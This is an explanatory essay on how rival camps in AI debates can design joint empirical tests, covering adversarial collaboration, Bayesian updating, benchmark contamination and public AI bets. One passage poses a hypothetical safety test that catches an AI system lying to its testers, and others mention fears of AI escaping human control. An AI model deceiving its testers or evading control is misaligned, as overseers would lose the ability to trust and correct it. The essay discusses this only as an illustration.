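# Which disagreements about advanced AI can be settled by joint empirical tests?

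## What is a joint test of a disagreement about AI?

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how capable it will become, how quickly it will change the economy and whether it could end in disaster. They mostly argue in essays and talks, and rarely name an observation that would change their minds. A joint test is meant to provide one. It is an observation that both sides agree in advance is relevant to their dispute, with a different prediction from each side and a rule for interpreting the result.

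One small dispute is over whether AI makes experienced programmers faster. An enthusiast points to code that used to take an afternoon and now takes ten minutes. An equally experienced doubter replies that the time saved now goes into reading, correcting and sometimes throwing away what the AI wrote. Both are describing real experiences, so more anecdotes won't settle the dispute.

Suppose an enthusiast and a doubter disagree about whether AI makes experienced programmers faster, and they try to agree on a way to measure it. They have to decide whether "faster" means less time to a first draft or less time until a colleague accepts the change, and whether "experienced" means ten years of programming or ten years with this particular code. They might settle on a test roughly like the trial that the research organisation METR ran in 2025. Programmers who know a project well list real tasks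 they were already going to do, a coin toss decides for each task whether they may use AI, and the time is measured until the change passes review. The enthusiast predicts that tasks with AI will take at least a fifth less time, and the doubter predicts no saving. They name the tools, set a date for counting the results, and each write down what they will concede if their prediction is wrong. They may still disagree after seeing the results.

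### Where the method came from

An adversarial collaboration is a study that people with opposed views design together, agreeing in advance on the method and on what each predicts. The term comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In a 2022 lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, he traced the idea to a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect they were both studying. Kahneman would design an experiment that Treisman's theory seemed unable to explain, get her to agree that the expected result would contradict her, and run it. The result would come out as he had predicted, but within minutes Treisman would find a reason why it fitted her view after all. He did the same when she designed a test of her own.

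Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". Before an experiment, people reason forward from their theory and struggle to find the extra assumption that would rescue it. Once they know the result, they can work backward to that assumption, which is much easier. In the programmer test, a doubter who loses could say that the tasks were unusually simple, and an enthusiast who loses could say that the programmers used the tools badly or used last year's tools. Philosophers of science use the term "auxiliary assumptions" for the background assumptions a test needs, here about tools, prompts or effort. The losing side can blame these assumptions, sometimes correctly.

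A harder case led Kahneman to write the procedure down. People often judge it more likely that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig held that this error, the conjunction effect, disappears when the question asks for frequencies, and that Kahneman's earlier results arose because some people read "and" as something closer to "or". Kahneman disagreed. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes how both parties agree on the tests and then conduct them with the help of an arbiter, in this case Barbara Mellers. Kahneman says the key rule of their protocol is that both sides accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more experiment once the results are in. This rule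 allows for the fifteen points. The protocol also requires the arbiter to keep records, because adversaries argue about what exactly they had predicted.

An *Erratum* (2001), printed four months after the paper, acknowledged that Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already used much the same method with Edwin Locke. Their 1988 study was about whether it helps people to take part in setting their own goals.

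Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have since built a programme around the idea at the University of Pennsylvania. With two colleagues, they argued for it in *Keep your enemies close* (2022). They say behavioural scientists have so much freedom in choosing what to measure that defenders of a theory can keep picking definitions under which it survives. In their view, the newer norms of open science do not prevent this, but a rival who helps to choose the definition might.

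There is little evidence on how well this works. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 such projects. The 29 who replied had worked on 13 of them. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration but thought well of the result. The projects rarely produced a clear winner and usually led to a better understanding of the problem. One respondent said that people don't much change their minds, they "just open them a little wider". The survey probably gives a favorable picture of the method, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied and two of the three investigators are its chief advocates. Kahneman's own three experimental collaborations all had messy results, with both sides wrong about something. He was disappointed at first but later came to approve, reasoning that an adversary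 pushes for the experiments most likely to embarrass you.

### The parts of a joint test

Before a joint test can start, the two sides have to write down their positions, a measure they both accept, predictions that differ, a date, and a rule for what each side will concede.

Stating the positions is hard because opponents often use the same word for different things. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (Blohm, Peters et al., 2024) reviews 15 teams of rival scientists that a neuroscience conference brought together to plan how to resolve their disputes. Some teams found that they had mostly been disagreeing about vocabulary, and the controversy faded. More often, a team could not simply translate a word like "generalization" and had to break it into narrower, measurable concepts. Arguments about AI also rely on such words, including "reasoning".

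Breaking a word up in this way is part of operationalisation, which means turning a vague claim into something people can observe and score. "AI makes programmers faster" became "changes pass review sooner on tasks where AI is allowed by coin flip". The new version usually leaves out part of the original claim. For example, the enthusiast may care most about projects that nobody would have attempted without AI, and timing tasks that people had already planned doesn't measure those.

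A good measure may also fail to matter to one of the parties. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute, and the same question can be a crux for one person but not for another. Suppose the enthusiast expects AI to speed up all of science because of what it does for programmers. A bad result in the programmer test would then weaken the enthusiast's view. The doubter, however, might accept a good result and say that programming never held science back. They want a question that is a crux for both of them, but there may not be one.

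As for how far the predictions must differ, there is some arithmetic for that. Tetlock and Mitchell, in *Unconscious Prejudice and Accountability Systems*, a paper from 2009, took up a bitter dispute over whether unconscious racial bias leads managers to discriminate at work. They ask each side to say how probable a given result would be if its own view were right, and how probable if the other side's were. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, that is, how much more probable the result is on one hypothesis than on its rival. The ratio then goes into Bayes' rule:

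posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Tetlock and Mitchell imagine a sceptic who is 80% confident, or holds odds of 4 to 1, that the standard test of unconscious bias predicts nothing of consequence in realistic settings. Then an experiment with experienced managers finds that the test does predict bias, even where the managers know a lot about each candidate and must justify their decisions. If that result was four times as probable on the other side's view, the likelihood ratio is 1/4, the odds fall to 1 to 1, and the sceptic's confidence should drop to 50%. A second result with the same ratio should lower it to 20%, though Tetlock and Mitchell admit that scientists rarely change their minds this much. When the ratio is close to 1, both sides expected much the same result, so the study can't change either side's confidence much, however well it is run.

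The date keeps the loser from asking for more time. The test also needs a resolution criterion, the written rule that decides how a forecast or bet comes out. In the programmer test, the rule would have to cover tasks that somebody abandons halfway. It would also have to cover a result that neither party predicted, such as a saving of 8%.

A resolution criterion establishes what happened but not what anyone should now believe, so a joint test needs a separate rule about concessions. For the sceptic above, the concession is moving from 80% to 50%. Tetlock and Mitchell also asked each side to declare in advance the level of confidence at which it would give up its preferred policy. Otherwise, people who lose a factual argument can keep the policy by quietly changing their standard of proof.

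### Debates, benchmarks, experiments, bets and forecasts

Several familiar practices have only some of these parts. A debate has two positions but often few of the other parts. Kahneman complained that in scholarly debates, critics caricature the opposing view, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare total victory.

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, can serve as the measure in a joint test if the people who disagree say beforehand what a given score would mean. Otherwise, when a score rises from 40% to 90%, one person can conclude that the systems have gained general ability, and another that they were well prepared for those particular tasks.

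An experiment that one camp designs alone can be excellent science and still fail to persuade the other camp. Kahneman thought that bias enters before any data are collected, because researchers' intuition leads them to experiments that will probably support their view. Joint design isn't always necessary, though. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, cite Arthur Eddington's 1919 eclipse observations, which supported general relativity over the older theory of gravity without it. In their account, adversarial collaboration differs in that the disputants themselves try to define results that would lower their confidence in their own theory.

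A bet comes closer to a joint test, because it has two parties, a date and a resolution criterion, and the loser pays. But the parties needn't agree that the outcome bears on the larger question. Someone can take a bet because the odds look generous, lose, and keep the same view.

One person can make a forecast alone, by assigning a probability to an event and waiting for the outcome. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock et al., 2014) proposed contests between forecasters to make intractable debates easier to resolve. Forecasts can become a joint test if two camps give clearly different probabilities on a question that both regard as a crux.

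### The main camps

Disputes about advanced AI tend to involve four camps, which divide over how fast AI will advance and how dangerous it will be. Because these are separate questions, one person can easily belong to two camps.

People who expect fast transformation think AI will take over most intellectual work within years, not generations. Many of them expect AI research to be automated early, in which case each new set of systems would help build the next and progress would speed up.

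People who expect slow diffusion can accept that AI systems are impressive and improving. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use by firms and people. They think it determines how quickly AI affects the economy and society, because companies have to reorganise, regulators have to give approval, and workers have to learn. They point out that factories took decades to make good use of electricity.

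People worried about catastrophe fear that humans will build AI systems that are more capable than they are and whose goals they cannot control. Their worst case is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting collapse. Some of them think this is quite likely within their lifetimes.

Sceptics of that worry think it depends on a series of doubtful steps. Some doubt that AI will become so capable, while others expect very capable AI but think people will notice dangerous behaviour in time and correct it. Sceptics may still worry a good deal about other harms from AI.

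The programmer test is relevant to the disagreement about speed, but it provides very little evidence about whether people will lose control of AI. The disagreement about control needs its own tests, and in 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought worried experts and sceptics together to look for some.

### Most feasible when least needed

"Adversarial collaboration is most feasible when least needed," Tetlock and Mitchell wrote. It goes smoothly when the camps have testable theories, accept the same standards for testing them and respect each other, but such camps would probably settle their differences anyway. It is least feasible when it is most needed, because nobody agrees on what would refute a view, the available methods are second-best, opponents attack one another's motives, and their political allies treat any concession as weakness. Tetlock and Mitchell call these two conditions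 epistemic heaven and epistemic hell, and expect the best returns in a "murky middle" between them.

They placed the unconscious-bias dispute in that middle and gave their own proposal about a 50% chance of proving quixotic. The proposal eventually led to *On the Relationship Between Indirect Measures of Black Versus White Racial Attitudes*, an adversarial collaboration on whether measures of implicit attitudes correlate with discriminatory behaviour. Tetlock (2025) lists both Tetlock and Mitchell among the paper's authors.

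Joint tests may not be able to settle some disputes at all. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* warns that the method probably works less well when people disagree mainly about values or about what counts as valid evidence. The question about programmers is fairly well suited to a joint test, since everyone involved can measure how long the work takes, but the question about catastrophe has several features that make a joint test difficult.

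Tetlock and Mitchell would take a failure to arrange a collaboration as a sign that politics had spoiled the debate. With AI, another possible reason is that the machines in dispute don't exist yet. Anyone with a grant could have tested managers for unconscious bias in 2009, because the managers existed. But two camps that disagree about machines far more capable than today's could act in good faith, agree on every standard of evidence, and still be unable to make the observation they both want until those machines are built.

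## What makes a disagreement testable in the near term?

Two camps can't test an AI system that doesn't exist yet, but many disagreements about existing systems can't be settled by testing either. The two sides may agree on the facts without noticing because they use a word differently, or they may know they agree on the facts but want different things. An experiment can't help in either case, so it makes sense to rule these out first.

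### Facts, words and values

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when people agree on the relevant facts and differ only over the language. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. People who disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel have nothing left to argue about once they distinguish two meanings of "go round". He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it.

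Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and checking whether the two sides can still state something they disagree about. For a question like "What is X?", he gives each definition its own label. Suppose an optimist says that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived, and defines it as systems that do most office tasks as well as an employee. A doubter says it hasn't, and defines it as systems that learn an unfamiliar job as fast as a person does. We can call these AGI₁ and AGI₂. If both think that AGI₁ is here and AGI₂ isn't, they agree about what current systems can do. If they still disagree about whether AGI₁ will put many office workers out of a job, they have found a better question. Banning the word "understanding" might similarly leave the question of whether a model still solves a puzzle after someone rewords it. Chalmers grants that words sometimes matter in themselves,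 for example when a contract depends on them.

Experts can also give very different probabilities while agreeing on how strong the case for catastrophe is. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) starts from two groups of forecasters who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and 25%. Lohn proposes that each expert split 100% into certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is then the first share divided by the sum of the first two. A sceptic with 0.05% for, 49.95% against and 50% unknown gets 0.1%, while a worried expert with the same 0.05% for, 0.15% against and 99.8% unknown gets 25%. Nobody asked the forecasters for these shares, so this is only a possible explanation of their disagreement, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons point to a real difference over the evidence too.

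Differences in values are harder to resolve. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI, including guests who never met. Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can make people less lonely. Andrew Huberman was concerned about AI's growing role in relationships because he thought real human contact was preferable. He didn't contest the measured drop in loneliness, so another trial showing the same drop would give him no reason to change his mind.

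Most of the disagreements they found were not like this. They had three language models break the guests' arguments into premises and look for where optimists and pessimists contradict each other. On existential risk, claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the others were resolved. Forecasts made up 26%, claims about the present 19% and values 11%. On jobs, forecasts made up 48%. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from one technology-minded podcast and the models had to infer many values that guests didn't state. But if the pattern is roughly right, evidence could eventually settle most disputes about AI risk, though people can check few of them today.

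### Six conditions

A factual dispute is testable in the near term if:

- the two sides predict different things soon
- they accept the same measure
- the system they disagree about exists
- they fix their auxiliary assumptions before the test
- the observation is safe and comes in time to matter
- the result would change someone's view of the larger question

Two people who disagree about whether next year's models will finish a month-long programming project unaided can expect an answer next year. The disagreement between *AI 2027*, which predicts fast transformation, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts gradual change, will take longer to settle. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the *AI 2027* forecast has rapid acceleration starting only around the time AI automates AI research, and until then the two forecasts may look much alike.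 In cognitive science, where theories are written as computer models, software can search for the experiments on which rival theories disagree most, as *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) describes. People arguing about the future of AI rarely have theories that precise.

A shared measure is easiest to find when success is obvious. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) includes 71 hacking exercises that a model passes by capturing a "flag", and both sides of a disagreement can see whether it did. A measure can also lose its support. For about a year and a half, AI companies reported their models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI had created from an older benchmark. Then OpenAI stopped using it and advised other developers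 to do the same, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed out that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a compromised benchmark can make rivals look better. Anyone with a long-running bet on those scores would have had trouble settling it.

Anyone with access to a released model can test whether it can break into a simulated network. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, which nobody can test yet. Even after superintelligence exists, ten years of successful control wouldn't refute him, because control could still fail later.

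Testing on the simulated network is also safe, because a successful attack harms nobody. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and an optimist about these risks, expects defensive AI systems to contain the damage from harmful ones. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe. The most direct way to settle this would be to let a catastrophe start. Lohn hopes catastrophes will remain too rare to show which method of estimating them is more accurate. A safe observation can still come too late. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but Dalio doubts that the resulting inequality will correct itself. Employment and income statistics might settle that in ten or fifteen years, long after governments have had to choose a policy.

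The last condition is that the question is a crux for at least one side. Koçak and colleagues found that four of the points dividing LeCun and Yampolskiy would disappear if the two agreed on whether AI's abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Evidence about that would matter a great deal to their dispute, whereas another loneliness trial would matter very little to Huberman. This condition can conflict with the need for a shared measure. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration among theories of consciousness, warns that searching for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to peripheral questions. AI camps could easily make the same mistake by agreeing to test whether a model will pass an exam that neither camp cares about.

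### The Duhem–Quine problem

The remaining condition, fixing auxiliary assumptions, is the hardest to meet in full. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a hypothesis yields no predictions without such assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one assumption is wrong, but not which. He concluded that no single experiment can decisively refute one theory and prove its rival. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem.

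The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two cases that show why underdetermination is a practical problem. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and Mercury's orbit remained unexplained until Einstein. Astronomers couldn't tell from the failed predictions alone that an unknown planet was the cause in the first case but not in the second. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied to Quine that some ways of explaining away a failed prediction are much more reasonable than others, even if logic permits them all.

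In disputes about AI, people who dismiss a low score usually say the model was badly prompted, and people who dismiss a high score usually say the benchmark was in the training data. Both objections are sometimes correct.

The complaint about prompting is about elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools and computing budget used to get a model's best performance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study that gave Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. McFadyen and colleagues tested newer models on seven benchmarks. They allowed ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and let the models submit up to 999 answers to a problem. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, and newer models usually gained more. In one version, though, the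 model was told after each attempt whether its answer was correct, and a doubter could fairly object that real work seldom comes with such feedback. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) conclude that a claim about ability that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

The complaint about training data is just as serious. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It also examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct answers. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, not 59.4% of the benchmark, as The Decoder reported. Leaked answers therefore raised scores while faulty tests lowered them.

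In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) calculates how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory and in the auxiliary assumption used to test it. His example is a nineteenth-century astronomer who is 90% confident in Newton's theory and 60% confident in the auxiliary assumption that influences such as tidal friction are too small to affect the moon's apparent motion. The astronomer then learns that the moon is speeding up in a way that the two together can't explain. The astronomer's confidence in the theory should fall only to 89.7%, while confidence in the assumption should fall below 1%. Doubting the assumption rather than the theory is reasonable here because almost no rival theory could explain the moon's motion any better.

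In a joint test, a rival has usually predicted the failure. Suppose an enthusiast is 90% sure that a model can do a certain kind of task and 60% sure that the setup is good enough to show it. If both are true, the model will pass. The doubter says it can't do the task and will certainly fail. When it fails, Dorling's reasoning gives

P(able | failed) = P(able) × P(bad setup) / [P(able) × P(bad setup) + P(not able)]

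which is 0.36 / 0.46, or 78%. Now suppose the two sides had first improved the setup until the enthusiast was 99% sure of it. The same failure would bring the enthusiast down from 90% to 8%. How much a failed test can teach the enthusiast therefore depends heavily on what they agreed before running it.

Michael Strevens objected in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001) that the standard calculation assumes, without argument, that Duhem's problem has a solution. This is probably not a serious problem for two camps that have already agreed to assign probabilities to both claims.

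The enthusiast could choose the prompts and tools, and the doubter could write new problems and keep them private until the test. They would agree on the number of attempts and the feedback. They could also follow McFadyen and colleagues in reporting scores over a range of computing budgets. The result will still be open to some dispute, because a score that stops rising may reflect a limit of the model or of the method. The losing side can also revise its theory, a problem that *Methodological issues in consciousness research* raises about joint tests of consciousness theories that take years and cost millions of dollars.

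### How far one result should move two people

Even with everything fixed, one result rarely brings two people into agreement. Suppose an enthusiast gives 80% to the hypothesis that a model can manage long, unfamiliar projects, and a doubter gives it 30%. They design a test and agree that a positive result has probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so each of them multiplies their odds by 3:

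enthusiast: 4 to 1 becomes 12 to 1, or about 92%

doubter: 3 to 7 becomes 9 to 7, or about 56%

A negative result has probability 0.1 if the hypothesis is true and 0.7 if it is false, so the enthusiast and the doubter each divide their odds that it is true by 7. The enthusiast's probability falls to about 36% and the doubter's to about 6%.

The enthusiast and the doubter start 50 percentage points apart. A positive result narrows the gap to 36 points, and a negative one narrows it to about 31. The doubter would need three independent positive results to reach the 92% that the enthusiast reaches after one. Their forecasts of the test result are 30 points apart, closer than their initial views. The enthusiast expects a positive result with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%, and the doubter with probability 48%.

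This assumes that they agree on the likelihoods. Suppose the doubter suspects that the test problems leaked into the training data, and thinks the model would pass with probability 0.8 even if the hypothesis were false. The doubter's likelihood ratio for a pass is then 0.9 / 0.8, so a pass moves the doubter only from 30% to about 33%. The enthusiast still goes to 92%. The gap between them grows from 50 points to about 60, although both have reasoned correctly from their own assumptions.

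People who declare an excuse before a test have to accept that a favorable result will also count for less, while those who find one after seeing the result do not. A doubter who says in advance that a pass would mean little has to accept that a failure would mean less too. A failure would then lower this doubter's estimate only to about 18%, not to 6%. Likewise, an enthusiast who warns beforehand that the prompts are poor gets less credit for a success.

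Sometimes the two sides even disagree about which view a result supports. Suppose a safety test catches an AI system lying to its testers. A worried expert might think this result is three times as likely if AI will eventually escape human control as if it won't. A sceptic might think it is half as likely, because catching the lie suggests that safety testing works. If they put the probability of escape at 80% and 30% before the test, they would now put it at 92% and 18%.

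It may be worth testing the likelihoods first. People can investigate whether test problems leaked into an existing system's training data by comparing its scores on the old problems with its scores on equally hard new ones. It is much harder to check what catching an AI lying means, because that depends on how future systems behave when nobody catches them.

Judged only by how people usually state them, seven current disputes about AI meet the conditions to very different degrees:

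| Dispute | Conditions it seems to meet | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI make people faster at their tasks? | Different predictions soon, shared measure, existing system, safe | May not change the larger view |
| Is scaling reaching its limits? | Different predictions soon, safe | The larger models don't exist yet, and people measure progress differently |
| Do models "really reason"? | Existing system, safe | Partly verbal, with easy excuses about prompts and training data |
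| Do new abilities appear suddenly? | Existing system, safe | The choice of measure is itself in dispute |
| Will AI quickly transform the economy? | Matters to the larger view | Slow to show, with many other possible causes |
| Can AI automate AI research? | Matters to the larger view | No agreed measure, and full automation doesn't exist yet |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe? | Matters to the larger view | The system doesn't exist, and the direct observation is neither safe nor timely |

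## What have public bets about AI settled?

Bets are the most common kind of test that both sides of an argument about AI have accepted in advance, but the bettors seldom agree on what the loser should believe afterwards.

### Pictures, exams and medals

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image models would soon get better at combining the parts of a prompt. The best models could draw everything a prompt mentioned but often combined the parts wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox that was wearing lipstick, a model might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix this. Vitor thought the errors showed that the models had no internal model of the world, and that truly fixing them might take human-level AI. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) gives the terms. The best model available on 1 June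 2025 would make ten images for each of five prompts, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five, at least one image was correct in every detail. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Three months later Alexander published *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Google's Imagen had correctly drawn a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail and a farmer with a red basketball. Readers objected, so Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had his staff grade the pictures. They accepted the cat but rejected the other two, partly because the bell looked like a globe and the ball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) still gave a 90% chance of a win in 2023, but Chen's team then passed the next generation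 of models on two of the five prompts. In June 2025 ChatGPT 4o got all five right, and Gwern ruled for Alexander after deciding that a ball in a yellow-tinted picture counted as red.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, accepted that Alexander had won the specifics of the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, roughly the ability to build and understand wholes from their parts. Alexander reported that 4o failed on a longer prompt about a fox reading a newspaper. He thought this was a difference of degree between AI and people, but a doubter could call it a difference in kind, and the bettors had never agreed how to tell which it was.

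The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet with the researcher Matthew Barnett after ChatGPT got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm. Caplan reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Barnett will choose an AI by 30 January 2029 to sit Caplan's six most recent midterms, and Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A on at least five. Caplan will grade the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok. Three months after they made the bet, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm ChatGPT had taken, enough for an A.

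"Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. After that result, he declined to concede the bet because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. He also wondered whether his own blog post had leaked into the training data, though knowledgeable friends assured him it hadn't. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* describes a later trial, in which the model got another A on a new exam.

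Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, researchers who both worry about AI catastrophe, staked only their reputations on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, between 2022 and 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also wrote that if he lost, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's power, from 30% to 50%.

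OpenAI announced a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad on 19 July 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also reached the gold standard, with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Christiano confirmed the outcome. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold a 16% probability and Christiano had given it 8%, so the likelihood ratio was 2 in Yudkowsky's favor, which Christiano called one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have favored Christiano by only 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1.

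### Two bets that are still open

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, judges chat by text with hidden people and a hidden computer and try to pick out the computer. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview the computer and three people, for two hours apiece. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness has to match or beat that of at least two of the people. Each bettor has a seat on the committee that works out the details, along with a third member whose view falls between theirs.

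AI has already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In five-minute chats, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character and 36% of the time when it wasn't, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in a follow-up with 15-minute chats, judges chose GPT-5 59% of the time. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran games of 30 to 100 minutes in Finnish, expecting ChatGPT 5.2 to fail. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

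These results favour Kurzweil, but the Finnish judges asked only about five questions each and were answering someone else's questions at the same time. When Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), only one participant misidentified the computer. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a much older model, so their result is weak evidence about whether a current one could last two hours. Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029 if he finds the money for it. He has been strict so far. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed in 2014, he found it lacking (*How hard should the Turing test be?*, 2014), although accepting the claim would have helped his side.

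Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Their joint piece, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The loser will give money to a charity the winner chooses, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does. Both accept that doing eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. A panel of judges will decide which tasks AI could do with modest resources, perhaps a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks per task, so a task can count even if nobody has attempted it.

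A rough check in December 2026 gives:

| Task | Can AI do it? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and summarise it accurately | Probably | Knowing when to laugh is hard to score |
| Answer searching questions about a new novel | Probably | Reliability over a whole book |
| Write obituaries to *New York Times* standard | Probably | Occasional invented details |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Probably not | Weak learning from experience |
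| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Probably | One false citation is a failure |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Unclear | "Bug-free" is a very high standard |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books almost unaided | Probably not | Depends on the judges' taste |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays almost unaided | Probably not | Depends on the judges' taste |
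| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries almost unaided | Unclear | AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, but judges must weigh the human part |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Probably | A clarification asks for 20 successes out of 20 |

To win, Brundage would need AI to complete all the likely tasks and three of the five doubtful ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to learn a complex board game from experience. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that the coding tasks AI completes 90% of the time will stay far smaller than those it completes half the time. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance in early 2025. He probably remains the favourite, mainly because AI could fail both literary tasks, and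 Brundage would lose if it failed any others.

### What odds reveal about beliefs

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a year at some point before the end of 2033. The break-even probability is the one at which MacAskill's side would neither gain nor lose on average:

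stake / (stake + possible winnings) = 60,000 / (60,000 + 240,000) = 20%

If both sides care only about expected money, we can infer from the odds that MacAskill's side puts the chance above 20% and Moll's side puts it below, but not how far above or below. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one bettor risked $5,000 to win $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026. The break-even probability was 16.7%, but that bettor put the chance of a crash at about 25%, and the other put it at about 4%.

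By the same calculation, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 91%. Marcus only has to think Brundage's chance is lower than that, so the two warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Even for Brundage, the figure is an unreliable guide to what he believes, because both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, and the result affects only the choice of charity.

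### How a bet can miss the dispute

*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defined a crash as at least two of three events: OpenAI's annual revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falling below $400 million, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion in a quarter. By 2026 both AI companies had far outgrown their thresholds, and a commenter pointed out that the criteria had become impossible to meet. The bettor who predicted a crash would lose even if investment collapsed.

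Wide limits can cause trouble too. The forum user zeshen, in *zeshen's shortform*, quotes a 2026 wager by the writer Freddie deBoer that the economy will stay within certain limits until February 2029. DeBoer could win with unemployment at 18%, which most people would call a disaster. He could also lose if just one occupational category shed half its jobs, which zeshen thinks could happen fairly easily because some categories are so small.

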